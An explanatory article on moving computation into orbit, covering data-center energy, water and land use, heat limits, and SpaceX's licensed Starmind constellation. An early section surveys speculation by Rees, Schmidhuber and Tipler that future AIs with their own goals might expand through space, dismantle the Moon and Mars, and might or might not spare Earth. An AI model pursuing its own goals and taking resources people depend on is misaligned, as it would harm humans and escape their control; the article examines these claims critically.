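# Moving computation off Earth to reduce resource conflict with humans

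## The claim that machines would leave Earth to humans

Moving computation off Earth means running computers on satellites, or one day on the Moon or in orbit around the Sun, instead of in buildings on the ground. In the near term, several companies plan to build orbital data centers, which are satellites or groups of linked satellites that run computing workloads on their own solar power. Some scientists expect a much larger version, in which artificial intelligences one day have their own economy and take most of it into space. Both groups offer the hope that the move would ease resource conflict, meaning competition between machines and people for the same limited land, energy, water, materials or capacity to absorb heat.

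The argument is that machines could get what they need in space. A computer needs electricity and a way to shed heat, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, but it doesn't need air, soil or rain. On the ground, it competes with people because the power plants, cooling water and building land it needs are where people live. Space has no neighbors or weather, and some orbits have almost no night. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth, and machines that could run on that light would have little reason to compete with people for the sunlight that reaches Earth.

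### Watts, sunlight and orbits

A watt measures power, the rate at which energy flows. A small electric heater draws about a thousand watts, or one kilowatt. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large power plant, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. Electricity use is usually reported as energy, which is power multiplied by time, so a one-kilowatt heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, reports that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global electricity use. That is an average of about 47 gigawatts over the year.

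Above the atmosphere, at Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface facing the Sun directly receives about 1,361 watts per square meter. This figure, called the solar constant, varies by a few percent over the year as Earth's distance from the Sun changes. The ground receives much less because of night, clouds, the atmosphere and the low angle of the Sun for much of the day. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi gives an average of about 200 watts per square meter for the best sites on Earth, so a panel in constant sunlight in orbit has roughly a sevenfold advantage before launch costs. If panels convert a fifth of the light into electricity, generating a gigawatt in orbit takes about 3.7 square kilometers of them.

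Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter at Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, but that comes to some 174,000 terawatts, while the world's electricity use averages around 3 terawatts. The companies considering orbit today are short of grid connections and building permits, not sunlight. Sunlight itself would become scarce only in an economy thousands of times larger than the present one, and the scientists who expect machines to leave Earth are mostly thinking of an economy like that.

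Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometers above the surface. At 500 kilometers, a satellite circles the planet in about an hour and a half and can spend more than a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of this shadow. It passes close to the poles, tilted so that the extra pull of Earth's bulging equator turns the orbit by about one degree a day. This matches Earth's movement around the Sun, so the orbit keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time, although at lower altitudes it still passes through shadow for some minutes per orbit during part of the year.

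### Who expects machines to leave

The British cosmologist Martin Rees has often argued that machines would leave Earth to humans, usually while discussing what alien life might look like. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he wrote that Earth's biosphere does not constrain advanced AI and is "far from optimal" for it, so robotic builders would prefer the space between planets and stars. In a New Scientist comment piece, quoted in the news report *Deep space exploration could lead to emergence of new genetically modified humans*, he wrote that Earth would no longer seem "alluring" to such minds, which he found reassuring because "they would be likely to leave our descendants undisturbed."

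Rees starts with human settlers on Mars, badly adapted to the planet and free of Earth's regulators, who redesign themselves with genetic engineering and implants until some of their descendants are fully inorganic. These descendants never have to leave Earth because they arise elsewhere, whereas an AI economy that develops on Earth starts out sharing grids and supply chains with people. Rees appears to see this difference, since he wrote in *The Future of Spaceflight*, a text based on a May 2024 speech, that human survival on Earth "will depend on ensuring that AI remains 'benevolent'", a condition that distance alone would not meet.

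Rees's writing contains a further tension. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued that electronic minds would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere and might prefer zero gravity for building very large structures. They added that such minds need not be aggressive or expansionist, since natural selection would not have shaped them, but concluded that humans will be unable to fathom the motives of any they detect. If they are right about that, it weakens the reassurance that machines would leave Earth to humans as much as the fear that they would not. A machine's physical needs are some evidence of where it could live but much weaker evidence of what it will want.

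Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, told a United Nations-backed summit that AIs would come to see that most resources lie outside the "thin film of biosphere", and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He also told the Guardian, as quoted in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017), that AIs would see "little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere" and would go where the resources are. He estimated that the machines would need a few hundred thousand years to cover the galaxy in the speech, but a couple of million in the interview. He did not promise in either statement that Earth would go unused, and machines could expand into space while continuing to use it.

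The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler makes the claim most bluntly. *AI's Will Save Us All* (Tipler, 2015) argues that humans and AIs have no reason for violence, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet while AIs have the whole universe. Tipler predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back." He compares them to the humans who left East Africa's Rift Valley, where our species began, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. The comparison supports his conclusion poorly, because tens of millions of people live in and around the Rift Valley now. Humans spread over the planet but kept using the place they started from, and did not leave it to the other animals. The short essay also suggests that AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart, but gives no reason why AIs that did so would spare Earth.

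Bardi draws a similar hope from ecology, where some species share a landscape because each does best in a different part of it.

### What the companies promise

Firms that want to build orbital data centers also talk about Earth's resources, but in more practical terms. In November 2025, the US startup Starcloud launched a craft the size of a small fridge carrying one advanced NVIDIA chip. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, told O'Callaghan that computing in orbit gives access to enormous amounts of solar energy without boiling off fresh water for cooling, and that "it takes a huge burden off Earth's resources." The company imagines city-sized structures that would one day do a significant part of Earth's processing.

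In January 2026, SpaceX made a similar case to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses satellites. *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space* (Pashankar and Grush, 2026) reports that the company asked to launch up to a million satellites between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, in orbits with near-constant sunlight. SpaceX said the system would be cheaper and greener than data centers on land, use no water for cooling and rely less on batteries. It also called the constellation "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star.

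Another motive for moving data centers to orbit is the difficulty of getting permission to build them on Earth. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power…* (2026) reports that a new AI data center can wait five to 15 years for electricity in the worst places, with grid queues, permits and local opposition adding to the delay. Orbital companies argue that launching them could be quicker. Heatmap's *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026) describes space, along with the open sea, as a possible refuge from the public backlash against AI infrastructure. A company can want to avoid local opposition without any theory about the future of the biosphere, and this motive may do more than the others to get hardware launched.

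### Three claims under one heading

Put these statements side by side and at least three different claims come out, which people often run together.

The modest claim is that satellites can take some load off Earth's power systems. Johnston's remark about a burden lifted is a version of it. To carry even one percent of the 2024 load, satellites would need to deliver about half a gigawatt, which would take some 1.7 square kilometers of panels at the conversion rate used above. That is physically possible, but it is far more than one chip in a fridge-sized craft. Space Daily grants that orbital servers may reach a launch pad before a delayed project on the ground gets its power, but cautions that this is far from matching the largest data centers. A satellite also relieves the grid only if it does work that a data center on the ground would otherwise have done. If the owner builds both, the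 satellite does not reduce the grid's load.

The middle claim is that most growth in computing will happen off Earth. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said something close to this in Davos in January 2026, in remarks that Pashankar and Grush quote: "The lowest cost place to put AI will be space", within two years or at most three, which means by early 2029. Even if Musk is right about cost, rockets and factories will limit how fast computing can grow in orbit. Computing on Earth could also still grow considerably under the middle claim. As an illustration, if computing grew to ten times its 2024 power use and four-fifths of the increase went to orbit, data centers on Earth would still go from 47 gigawatts to about 132, nearly three times the load that people already complain about.

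The strong claim is that machines will therefore leave Earth's biosphere alone. Tipler asserts this, Rees considers it likely, and Schmidhuber supplies the premise about resources. SpaceX and Starcloud do not make the claim in these statements, and their plans do not depend on it. SpaceX's satellites are supposed to serve billions of people on the ground. In the companies' plans, "moving to space" means that an owner puts equipment there, whereas Rees and Schmidhuber describe a population of machines with its own goals. The companies' success would show that the hardware works, but it would provide very little evidence about what machines with their own goals would do with Earth.

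### What the strong claim needs

The argument from "computers can run in space" to "Earth is left to humans" has five steps, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

1. Power and cooling work. The satellites have to collect enough sunlight and get rid of the heat through radiators, surfaces that emit it as infrared light, because a vacuum offers no air or water to carry it off. Space Daily's *A typical AI-focused data centre…* (2026) calls orbital computing physically plausible, and lists radiators, launch mass, networking, radiation and debris as the things that decide whether it can scale.
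2. The cost is bearable, for most computing and not only for the few jobs that suit a satellite.
3. The machines stop drawing on Earth. A computer in orbit whose chips, panels and rocket fuel all come from the ground has moved its power supply and left the rest of its appetite behind.
4. The new room lasts. An economy that keeps growing can fill a very large space, and then the old competition returns.
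5. Someone chooses not to use Earth as well.

The modest claim requires only working power and cooling at a bearable cost, and only for some workloads. The middle claim requires the same things at a far greater scale. The strong claim requires every step on the list. If each of the five steps has a four-in-five chance and they are independent, the strong claim has about a one-in-three chance. The steps are not fully independent, however. Cheap launch would help with several of them at once, while the fast growth that makes space worthwhile would also use up the new room sooner.

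Unlike the rest of the argument, no engineering result can settle whether machines would choose to spare Earth. Plentiful sunlight elsewhere reduces what anyone would give up by leaving Earth alone, but it does not make anyone do so. Critics of the strong claim reply that the size of the solar system does not protect any particular planet in it. Tipler relies on a prediction that AIs will be born with a peaceful, scientific attitude, and Rees on the hope that they stay benevolent. A company with both satellites and data centers on the ground would need a separate reason to close the data centers, and being able to expand in orbit is not obviously such a reason while the data centers are still profitable.

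## What computing competes with people for on Earth

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and 17 percent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a 2026 United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, estimated that AI used a fifth of data-center electricity in 2025 and could use two-fifths by 2030.

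Data centers use a larger share of electricity in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory earlier estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 by 2028. Its June 2026 revision, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimated 192 terawatt-hours for 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. It projected 464 terawatt-hours for 2028 and 649 for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 for 2030. The 649 terawatt-hours would be 11.8 percent of US electricity.

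The American and global forecasts are hard to reconcile, since Berkeley's 649 terawatt-hours for the United States is more than two-thirds of what the IEA expects for the whole world. Different methods probably explain part of the gap. Smith and colleagues start from market analysts' forecasts of chip shipments, assume that every custom AI chip ends up in the United States, and do not model changes in the supply of grid power. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the faster scenarios less likely. The Berkeley figure is therefore closer to how much electricity the industry would like to use.

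Demand from data centers is also spread unevenly, which national averages don't show. Data centers used nearly 26 percent of Virginia's electricity in 2023. In Ireland they used 21 percent that year, more than all urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a United Nations press release.

### Water and land today

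Data centers use a small share of national water supplies, but a single site can strain a town's supply. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles records for 65 large facilities, mainly from Google and Microsoft. The median facility took about 121,000 gallons (460,000 liters) a day, and the largest took 3.9 million gallons. About three-quarters of the water was fit to drink. A typical facility returned only a quarter of what it took, and much of the rest evaporated in cooling equipment.

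Data centers need the most cooling on the hottest days, when households also use the most water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) argues that annual totals hide this problem, because a water utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Danelski, writing about the research for the University of California, reports that American data centers could need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of extra peak capacity within four years, a range that includes New York City's typical daily supply.

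Much of the water that data centers require is used by the power plants that supply them. Two Harvard researchers estimated that 472 large American data centers account for about 300 billion liters a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating their electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Solar panels and wind turbines use very little water, so switching to them would remove most of this demand without moving computation off Earth. The University of Texas at Austin's *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026) estimates that cooling and powering data centers will account for 3 to 9 percent of the state's water use by 2040, a wide range that reflects how little operators disclose.

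The United Nations University figures are the largest in circulation. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of data-center electricity at 4.5 trillion liters in 2025 and 9.3 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about 0.2 percent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometers of water that people withdraw each year. The press release compares it to the basic household needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, which makes it seem larger than it is because households use little water compared with farms. Water saved in Virginia also would not be available to a village in Niger.

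Land is even less of a constraint in total. Aczel and colleagues estimated that supplying electricity to data centers took up 6,900 square kilometers in 2025 and would take up 14,500 in 2030, about one ten-thousandth of the world's land. But in the United States, planned construction is shifting to rural areas, where power and water systems are often small. According to a Pew Research Center analysis that Cooley and Shimabuku cite, 87 percent of existing data centers there are in urban areas, while more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

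### What households pay

Whether data centers raise other people's power bills seems to depend mostly on whether the grid has spare capacity. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that data centers slightly lowered American household rates from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. Developers might pick states where power is going to stay cheap, which would make data centers look harmless in a simple comparison between states. To avoid this bias, the researchers used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Highway length helps predict where data centers went, and they argue that it has no other link to power prices after adjusting for population and economic output.

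By this method, every 10 percent increase in data-center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4 percent. Much of a power bill pays for lines and plants that cost the same however much electricity flows through them, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. The method's weak point is its reliance on highways, because states with a lot of highway also tend to have open land for new power plants and lines, which could hold prices down with or without data centers. Watten and colleagues also warn that future supply limits could reverse the effect.

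Data centers may already be raising electricity bills in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that the grid's independent market monitor tied data centers to $6.3 billion of the latest auction's costs and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over four auctions. These figures overstate the effect on bills, because capacity is a fraction of wholesale costs, and wholesale costs are only part of a retail bill (PJM, 2026). Using a broader measure, Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that data centers accounted for 9 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, when those costs rose 46 percent.

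Some of the cost comes from unbuilt data centers. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from its demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia et al., 2026) models what would happen in Texas if all 371 announced data-center projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, were running by 2030. With 2023's weather, household electricity costs in the model rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 in a hot month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges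 for new transmission lines. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Developers will surely cancel some of those projects, but the price effect shrinks proportionally less than the load. The wholesale part of the increase was 1.12 cents with all of the announced load and still 0.67 cents with only a quarter of it.

### A shortage of connections

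About 70 percent of Americans say they oppose having a data center near them, according to a survey that Watten and colleagues cite. People object to noise, air pollution, water use and the prospect of higher bills. State legislators have proposed bans on new construction, and many towns have imposed moratoriums. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers. It is too early to tell whether the pledge will reduce opposition.

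Permits are one of several things that run short before energy does. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) observes that the limit is often grid connection, transmission, equipment delivery times or firm capacity, meaning power that is available when the grid is under stress. A country can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to deliver another gigawatt to a particular town by next summer.

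The Texas model shows how much location matters. When Zhou and colleagues added 5 gigawatts of demand in Houston without any new infrastructure, the grid failed to deliver 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season. The same 5 gigawatts at Childress, a small town in north Texas, left 18,700 gigawatt-hours undelivered, most of what the new load would have drawn. For the full 38.9 gigawatts, building only generation and batteries cost an average of $16.7 billion a year. Allowing new transmission lines as well cut that to $4.5 billion.

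Power lines take years to approve and build. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including power plants, batteries, and large users like data centers. Some developers try to avoid the wait by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center draws. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, so these developers may have to wait for turbines instead.

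Orbital computing companies offer a way to avoid these problems, and the delays they describe are real. But the IEA estimates that better grid equipment and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of waiting projects to connect. Regulators might clear much of the backlog before companies could build a space industry. If so, the current shortage would be a poor reason to move computing off Earth.

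### The land a terawatt would need

The long-run case for moving computing off Earth depends on data centers using far more power than they do now. A terawatt is about 18 times their average load in 2025. If their power use kept growing after 2030 at the rate the IEA expects until then, about 14 percent a year, it would reach a terawatt around 2047.

Suppose desert solar farms supply it. Bardi's figure for the best sites on Earth is an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, counting nights. Panels that convert a fifth of this deliver 40 watts per square meter of panel. A solar farm also needs roads, and gaps between the rows to keep them from shading each other, so assume that panels cover a third of the site:

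200 × 1/5 × 1/3 ≈ 13 watts per square meter of land

Large American solar farms deliver roughly 13 watts per square meter in practice, so a terawatt takes about 75,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Panama. Battery losses and cooling might push that toward 100,000. As a rough check, land figures from Aczel and colleagues imply about 7.4 watts per square meter for today's mix of power sources, so a terawatt from that mix would take 135,000 square kilometers.

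| Average power | Land for solar farms | Compared with the Sahara | Compared with the world's cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terawatt | 75,000 km² | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 terawatts | 750,000 km² | 8% | 5% |
| 100 terawatts | 7.5 million km² | 82% | 47% |

The first terawatt of solar-powered computing would not have to threaten anyone's food supply, but it could in places, because developers like to build near existing power lines and customers, which are often near farms. Building in deserts instead could still affect the people and wildlife there. Somewhere between 10 and 100 terawatts, the choice of site stops helping much, and a solar-powered machine economy would compete with people for land on the scale of continents.

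Nuclear power needs far less land, so it is the obvious alternative for a machine economy that stays on Earth, but it has a different limit.

### The heat limit

Earth can get rid of the heat from computers only by radiating it to space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, while people use about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of energy from all sources, so human energy use has almost no direct effect on the planet's heat balance today. The greenhouse gases from burning fuel warm the planet far more than the heat released by burning it.

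If machines added heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, they would release 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts, or 60 times present human energy use. Averaged over Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square meters, that is about 2.4 watts per square meter.

Climate scientists measure greenhouse warming in the same unit. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that all human influences since 1750 had added about 2.7 watts per square meter by 2019, and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9. Heat equal to one percent of absorbed sunlight would nearly match the effect of all human influences since 1750, and it would add to any continuing greenhouse warming.

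The resulting temperature depends on whether the calculation includes feedbacks. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so Earth's surface, which averages about 288 kelvin (15 °C), would have to warm by about 0.25 percent, or 0.7 °C, to radiate 1 percent more heat. Some published estimates leave out feedbacks, which add to this warming. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water. With these feedbacks included, the panel's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Scaling that down gives 3 × 2.4/3.9, or about 1.8 °C, with a likely range of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 °C.

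This assumes that a watt of waste heat warms the planet as much as a watt of greenhouse forcing, which is only approximately true because machines would release their heat in clusters. The oceans would also delay the full warming by centuries. An advantage of waste heat over carbon dioxide is that it stops when the machines stop.

The time it would take to reach the 1 percent mark depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The table gives the time starting from all human energy use and from the 2025 electricity use of data centers alone, assuming that all of this energy is new heat.

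| Growth rate | Starting from all human energy use | Starting from data centers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 139 years | 338 years |
| 14% a year | 31 years | 76 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | 14 years |

If energy use grows 3 percent a year, it will reach the heat limit in the 2160s at the earliest. If computing's energy use doubled every year, computing alone would reach the limit by about 2040. No energy system of any size has ever grown that fast, and doing so would require factories that build more factories with very little human labor. Such growth could seriously damage the climate before the machines ran short of anything on Earth. With annual doubling, even a limit ten times higher would be reached only about three years later.

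The source of the energy also matters. The energy in uranium, or in the hydrogen a fusion plant would use, stays in the fuel until a reactor releases it, so all of it is new heat. A typical nuclear plant produces about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, two at the plant and one later at the computer. At that rate, Earth would reach the 1 percent mark at about 400 terawatts of nuclear electricity. Fusion plants that drive steam turbines would do little better.

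Most of the sunlight that ground solar panels absorb would have heated the Earth anyway. Over dark soil, panels barely change the total heat, since the fifth of the energy they convert to electricity also becomes heat once a computer uses it. Panels over bright desert add more heat because sand reflects more light than they do. If sand reflects a third of the light and a panel only a tenth, then at 200 watts of sunlight per square meter the panel absorbs about 47 watts more than the sand did, while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Solar farms on pale sand would therefore add roughly one watt of new heat per watt of electricity, still well below the three watts from nuclear power.

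Generating 400 terawatts of solar power would take 30 million square kilometers, about the area of Africa. A solar-powered machine economy on the ground would run out of land long before it reached the 1 percent mark. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would save land but still heat the planet, since most of that light would otherwise have missed Earth. Avoiding both limits requires moving the computers themselves off Earth.

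## The orbital data centers proposed and licensed so far

By early December 2026, companies had announced plans for more than a million orbital data centers and the United States had licensed one constellation of them, but only a few small computers were in orbit.

### What has flown

Starcloud's November 2025 satellite carried one NVIDIA H100, a chip that data centers on the ground use by the thousands. In December, Starcloud used it to run Gemma, a small open model from Google. EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* (2026) lists this as the first time a large language model ran in space. Starcloud also trained a tiny text generator on the works of Shakespeare. The flight showed that an ordinary data-center chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit. But an H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so the flight did little to test whether a satellite can power and cool a whole rack of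 them.

China had 12 computing satellites in orbit before Starcloud had one. ADA Space, a Chinese satellite company, launched them in May 2025 as the first part of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, according to an article cited in Marcy (2026), *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia paper, describes the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. If that is right, the constellation's backers may care less than a private company would about whether orbital computing is cheaper than computing on Earth.

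Network World's *Space data-center news* (2026) reports that the largest computing cluster in orbit in April 2026 belonged to Kepler Communications, a Canadian company that mainly relays data between satellites. EvoDefence counts 10 Kepler satellites with computers on board. Kepler, Starcloud and ADA Space had together launched at least 23 computing satellites.

### What companies have announced

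The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works to keep space usable, maintains a list of planned orbital data centers. The May 2026 version, in Shi and Christensen (2026), *To ODC or not to ODC*, has nine projects. The table adds each project's progress.

| Project | Country | Satellites planned | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | US | 1,000,000 | Licensed with conditions; first launch planned for 2027 |
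| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | Applied for a license; first test satellite launched in 2025 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | US | 51,600 | Applied for a license |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | US | 20,000 | Applied for a license |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 | First 12 launched in 2025 |
| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | US | 81 | Test launches planned for 2027 |
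| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | Announced |
| TakeMe2Space | India | 6 | Announced |
| Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more | Announced |

SpaceX accounts for 86 percent of the satellites on the list. These numbers are a poor forecast of launches, because it costs a company little to request satellites it will never launch. An analyst quoted by S&P Global warns of a large gap between the number of satellites companies request from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the number they launch.

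Google's plan is small by comparison and has a different purpose, which is to train large AI models. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which is hard across hundreds of kilometers of space. In Google's reference design, 81 satellites fly in a cluster about two kilometers across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart, so that lasers can carry data between them nearly as fast as cables on the ground. The cluster would follow a dawn-dusk orbit at an altitude of about 650 kilometers. Google and Planet, a company that runs Earth-imaging satellites, plan to test the hardware on prototypes first, and the final system may look different.

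Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded, applied in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600 satellites into sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 kilometers. It would pair them with 5,408 communications satellites. In its application, the company described demand for AI computing as "insatiable." Shi and Christensen point out that Blue Origin had never operated its own satellites.

In China, Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology lists only 16 satellites but reportedly has access to $8.4 billion in credit. That is a lot for 16 satellites of ordinary size, so the company may be planning much bigger ones. The main state-owned space contractor has also published a five-year plan that includes data centers in space.

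### SpaceX's application

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, to operate satellites as orbital data centers. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), lasers would connect the satellites to each other and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which would pass the data to the ground. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deadlines for launching satellites and its requirement to post a bond, which a company can forfeit if it misses those deadlines. Both rules are meant to discourage companies from claiming more than they will build.

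Days later, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company. The purchase gave SpaceX a large computing customer of its own, which also needed money. Tim Farrar, a satellite industry analyst, told SatNews that the application looked "quite rushed" and was probably meant to interest investors in SpaceX's coming stock market listing. When SpaceX filed to go public, it warned investors of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" in orbital data centers, as Shi and Christensen report. The warning contrasts with the urgency of the application, but it proves little by itself because companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings.

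SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, submitted to the FCC in March 2026, gives an example of how the company might arrange 998,240 satellites. Half would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, in rings of more than 11,000 satellites each, which works out to a spacing of about four kilometers. The other half would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and would spend between about a fifth and a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. Only half of the constellation would therefore get the near-constant sunlight that is supposed to be the main reason for going to orbit.

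SpaceX has changed the satellite's design since the application. EvoDefence describes a version from March that was more than 170 meters long and supplied 100 kilowatts. In June, SpaceX presented a design called AI1, which has a computer flanked by two large solar arrays and radiators. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that AI1 would initially supply an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives its size as 70 to 75 meters. SpaceX plans to build the satellites at a new factory in Bastrop, Texas.

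On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it is designing with SpaceX for these satellites. It has the same 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized system for data centers on the ground, but takes up a third of the space. Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026) quotes a report that it also tolerates more radiation and can recover when a stray particle corrupts its memory or logic. NVIDIA says other companies will be able to build on the design. NVIDIA expects orbital data centers to run finished AI models and process images from other satellites, but does not list training new models as a use.

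An AI1 satellite is roughly one cabinet of computers with a 70-meter power and cooling system around it. Matching a one-gigawatt data center on the ground would take about 8,300 of these satellites.

### The license

The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. Its Space Bureau, the staff office that handles satellites, issued the order under delegated authority, so the commissioners did not vote on it. None of the other American companies had a license for orbital data centers by then.

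SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 25, 2033, a tenth of the constellation by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 2040. Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* that missing any of these deadlines would void the license. SpaceX had asked for no deadlines, and the first one it received is very loose. If SpaceX launched only one satellite by the 2033 deadline, it would then have two years to launch 99,999 more. Canales (2026) writes in *Starmind* that the FCC did not require a bond. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite internet company that opposed the application.

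SpaceX also cannot yet use all the orbits the FCC approved. The FCC allowed six shells, or altitude bands, between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, but accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only below 600 kilometers. Before launching anything to the four shells above that, SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and ask for a change to its license. Every satellite in the layout from March would fly above 600 kilometers, so SpaceX cannot yet build that constellation.

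The FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX can move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun when they wear out, instead of bringing them down into the atmosphere within five years. The FCC said it didn't have enough information.

### Rivals, astronomers and the environment

Three organizations formally asked the FCC to deny the application: Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's satellite internet business. Amazon called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and argued that it would harm competition. SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself, since a constellation that never gets built can't hurt anyone. But both complaints can be true, because a company can discourage rivals from using an orbit by reserving it for satellites it never launches. SpaceX's better answer was that it had asked for no exclusive right to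 any orbit or radio frequency. It also calculated that the satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, though how often their paths cross those of other objects matters more than the volume they fill.

Five days after the petitions came in, while the application was still pending, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote on X that Amazon was about to miss its own launch deadline by roughly 1,000 satellites and should work on that instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands. Amazon's own delay left it poorly placed to call another company's plans unrealistic, and Carr's post gave it reason to doubt that its objections would get far.

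The astronomers were worried about sunlight reflecting off the satellites. SpaceX said it aimed to keep them at magnitude 7, slightly too faint to see without a telescope, but satellites that faint still leave streaks in telescope images. The American Astronomical Society answered that nothing in SpaceX's filing resolved its concerns about damage to publicly funded observatories. Some of the more alarming predictions are for much larger satellites. Marcy calculates that orbital data centers with solar arrays four kilometers across would outshine Venus, but an AI1 satellite is about a fiftieth of that width.

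The FCC rejected all three petitions. It said that its rules set no limit on the number of satellites in a constellation, and that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX had similarly argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, does not apply to satellites operating in space, and that other agencies already review rocket launches. SpaceX offered to start with fewer satellites and measure their effects on the atmosphere as the constellation grows.

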